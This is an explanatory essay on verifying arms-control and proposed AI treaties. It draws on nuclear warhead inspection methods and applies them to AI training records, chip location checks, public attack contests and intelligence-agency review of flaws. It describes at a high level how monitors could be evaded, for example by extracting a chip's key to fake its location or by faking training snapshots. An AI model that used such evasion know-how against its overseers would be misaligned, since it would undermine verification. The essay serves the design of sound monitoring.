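In a practice inspection in 2010, British officials played the nuclear-armed state of "Torland", and Norwegians played inspectors from "Luvania". For security reasons, the hosts would not explain how they had built the warhead container, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether the seals on it would work or whether the hosts could fool a radiation detector. The inspectors also left unsure how the building they had visited fitted into the process of dismantling a warhead. The two governments concluded that hosts should ask why each fact is secret, because they could safely share some of these facts with inspectors, such as certain details of a site's physical security.

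Agreeing on a threshold also helps a host who wants to cheat. Glaser, Barak and Goldston pointed out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the host then knows exactly which tricks will pass. For example, a test of plutonium quality cannot distinguish a warhead from a plain lump of the same metal.

The two sides also need to trust the device. The host wants to be the last to examine it in private, to make sure it leaks nothing, and the inspector wants the same, to make sure nobody has rigged it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed that the two sides design it together and build several copies. The host checks them all. The inspector then picks one at random for the inspection and takes at least one other home to dismantle.

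Suppose there are ten copies and the host has secretly rigged five. The chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and takes home a clean one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. If the inspector takes four copies home, the host does best by rigging only two, and the host's chance of success falls to about 11%. Both figures assume that the inspector can recognise a rigged copy by taking it apart.

Random selection is good protection against tampering, but not against a flaw that all ten copies share. A side that knows of a secret weakness in the agreed design could exploit it without tampering with any of the copies. The British and Norwegian engineers wrote two versions of their software in different programming languages to see which was easier to check. A hidden fault in one language's tools might affect only one version, but an error in the mathematics they share would affect both.

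### Comparing two warheads without seeing either

Glaser, Barak and Goldston published a more ambitious method in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a container holds the same kind of warhead as a reference warhead the inspector already accepts as real.

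The inspection sends neutrons through each object and counts how many reach a detector on the other side. Suppose 37 get through the reference warhead. The host must hide that number, because a grid of these counts would form a picture of the design. The two sides agree beforehand that every detector should read 100 at the end if the host is honest.

The host privately preloads two detectors with 63 counts each, so that 37 more will bring each total to 100. The inspector can't see the preloads but chooses which detector goes behind which object. If both objects let 37 neutrons through, both detectors end on 100. The inspector knew that number in advance, and so learns only that the objects match.

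If the container holds a fake that lets 52 neutrons through, its detector ends with a count of 115 and exposes the host. The host could try to hide the fake by preloading one detector with 48, so that the total comes to 100. But the inspector may put that detector behind the reference warhead, where it would end with 85. The host therefore has an even chance of escaping detection in each round, and a 1 in 32 chance of escaping it in all five. Glaser (2015) gave the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

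Counts vary by chance, and that variation could also reveal the secret. A count that averages 100 usually varies by about 10, the square root of 100. If the host set each preload to exactly 63, only the 37 neutrons from the warhead would vary, by about 6. An inspector who saw many readings could infer the 37 from that smaller variation. So the host preloads the detectors with real neutrons, and the total varies as much as an ordinary count of 100 would.

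In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the idea on blocks of aluminium and steel. Their detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, so neither side had electronics to tamper with. An identical set gave flat readings, as it should. The team easily caught three altered sets, including one with a steel block missing. Swapping one steel block for aluminium was harder to detect, with a 1.3% chance that the result was noise, and they recommended more testing or a stricter standard for such small changes.

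In June 2015, staff from the Sandia and Los Alamos weapons laboratories published a critique, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015). They noted that the method shows only that objects match, so a country could pass by declaring containers that are all empty. Someone must first establish that the reference warhead is real, perhaps by taking it from a deployed missile, and then guard it continuously. They thought the method's most valuable feature was that the inspector chooses only after the host has prepared everything. Their report is a good model for reviewing AI proposals, because experts from secret laboratories criticised an open design in public and gave reasons that anyone could check.

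Late choice would work well for AI training records. Suppose a company saves a snapshot of its model after each of 1,000 hours of training and gives inspectors a fingerprint of every snapshot, which locks in the records without revealing them. The inspectors then choose 60 of the hours and repeat that training on a computer both sides trust. If the company faked 50 of the hours, and a repeat always exposes a fake, its chance of escaping detection is less than 5%. But the inspectors would learn only that the records are true. They would still need other checks for undeclared training, and safety tests to learn whether the model is dangerous.

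### What public attacks can reveal

Sellers and officials may trust a security device for years because no skilled person has tried to beat it. Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos, and later at Argonne National Laboratory, that attacked tamper-indicating seals, which are supposed to show whether someone has opened a container. The team learned to defeat a wide range of seals, often in minutes and with simple tools, including some used for nuclear material. High-tech seals were not reliably better than cheap ones. Johnston also found that small design changes and better training in what to look for could make many seals much harder to beat. The team published general results but not full instructions for each attack.

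AI monitoring equipment also needs testing. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they recommend pilot programmes. Companies could start voluntary pilots in their own data centres before there is a treaty.

Some of the 2026 work is still at the design stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips, so that both sides could check it later. The design is schematic, and engineers would have to build the gateway to find out whether its box, wiring and software can withstand a determined attacker.

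*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to try out verification methods that a wider AI agreement could later adopt. One method checks a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer. However, someone who extracts the chip's secret key could put it in a decoy computer near the server and ship the real chip abroad. A public contest could measure how hard this attack is.

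The organizers of a useful contest would report failed attacks as well as successful ones. If 30 independent university teams all fail, another team of similar skill probably has less than a 10% chance of success, because at 10% the chance of 30 straight failures would be about 4%. This result would be weak evidence about how a state with 1,000 specialists and methods that no university knows would do. The contest would still expose the easier attacks, and the designers could repair each flaw before negotiators relied on the device.

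Public trials can also help cheats. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that its subject could guide evaders. The organisers could give designers several months to fix a flaw before publishing it and, like Johnston, leave out the instructions for exploiting it. If engineers can't fix the flaw, negotiators need to know before they sign, even if a few details leak. Secrecy is easier to justify for inspection dates and the samples inspectors will choose, since these change every time.

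### Who would pay for the trials?

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signers included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The tools would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026).

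OpenAI supported the aim and hoped to contribute to such work under US government leadership, according to a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, answered the letter with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They were not sure that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the downsides, but they still recommended faster work on verification technology, because without preparation a government that later wanted to slow AI would have no good way to do it. This is a strong argument for funding trials now, since trials commit nobody to a treaty.

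The best-documented response in Washington concerned domestic law. Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails* listed bills in September that would require companies to evaluate their models, build in "kill switches", or let rivals cooperate on safety without breaking competition law. House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared to rule out quick action, saying that emergency regulation would lose the race to China. The task force that President Trump set up in October also focused on existing law. These measures could make American companies safer, and the competition bill might help them run joint trials. But none would give inspectors from either the US or China a device they could trust in the other country's data centres.

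### Rules that can change quickly

Even a well-tested device will become outdated, so treaty writers often put technical details in an annex that is easier to change than the main text. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change to its lists of chemicals is approved without a full amendment if the treaty's executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. The change applies 180 days later. That is quick for a treaty, but a fast procedure does not help while governments that know about a gap stay silent, as happened with the Novichok agents.

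Nine months is also a long time in AI. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate MIRI cites, it falls by a factor of about 2.3 in 270 days. A limit that was right when an expert proposed it would be too loose by the time it took effect. An AI treaty could let a technical committee tighten a limit immediately for, say, 120 days, after which the change would lapse unless members confirmed it. Loosening a limit should probably require much wider agreement, since a mistake in that direction could be harder to reverse.

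Changing the rules quickly also has drawbacks. A company might build a $2 billion data centre under one rule and find that it breaks the next, and a government could use its seat on the committee to hurt a rival's industry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a looser model, the Financial Action Task Force, whose members agree on standards against money laundering and review one another's compliance without a formal treaty. Such a body could update its standards easily, but it would be better at checking ordinary chip records than at finding a secret military project, which its owner would keep out of the review.

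### Would an agency report the flaw it found?

Intelligence agencies could fill part of the gap that public trials leave. The NSA, for example, could attack a proposed monitoring device and publish only whether it succeeded, roughly how much effort the attack took, and whether the designers had since fixed the problem. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its full report, so that when it released the report years later, readers could confirm nobody had altered it. It would need to add a long random number to the report before taking the fingerprint, so that outsiders couldn't use the fingerprint to check guesses about short or predictable contents.

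Releasing a conclusion without explaining how it was reached has worked before, when outsiders could test something released with it. The 1995 change to the hash function SHA came without an explanation, but outside researchers could check the change itself. They had nothing to test in the Senate's 1978 summary clearing the NSA over the encryption standard DES.

The main objection is that an agency may prefer to keep the flaw secret so it can spy or help its own country hide a breach of the treaty. The NSA and China's Ministry of State Security would both face this temptation. The NSA kept the EternalBlue exploit secret for years. The suspected backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG is a reason not to let an agency supply any unexplained part of the design.

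An agency is therefore more believable when it says a device has a flaw than when it says the device has none. An agency that reports a flaw gives up something it could have used, while a clean verdict may mean either that the device is sound or that the agency is keeping quiet. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a device has a serious flaw that both the American and the Chinese agency would find. The table shows the chance that the device has the flaw despite clean verdicts, if each agency decides independently whether to report it.

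| Chance that an agency reports a flaw it finds | After one clean verdict | After clean verdicts from both |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 18% | 10% |
| 90% | 4% | 0.4% |

Review by an agency that hides half of the flaws it finds still reduces the risk noticeably, and a rival agency's review reduces it further. The improvement would be smaller than if the agencies hid flaws independently, because both would be most tempted to hide the same unusually useful ones. An agency might also report a flaw that doesn't exist to delay a treaty its government dislikes. The treaty could discourage this by requiring reviewers to demonstrate the attack on a sealed device in front of both sides, without having to explain how it works.

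An agency also has reasons to disclose the flaws it finds. If the NSA hides a flaw in the treaty's monitoring devices and China finds it too, the United States may miss a violation the devices were meant to detect. AI models have probably made such independent discoveries more common. Treaty designers can reduce the benefit of hiding a flaw by replacing the devices with a different design every two years, since the flaw would then soon lose its value. Keeping the devices off outside networks would also make a flaw less useful for spying.

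None of this would stop an agency that values one successful deception more than the treaty. Designers therefore need another way to detect cheating that wouldn't fail for the same reason, such as whistleblowers or records of chip sales. They should also decide beforehand what happens if a device turns out to be broken. A treaty could require extra inspections until engineers replace it, so that an agency or company can report a flaw without fearing that the whole agreement will collapse.
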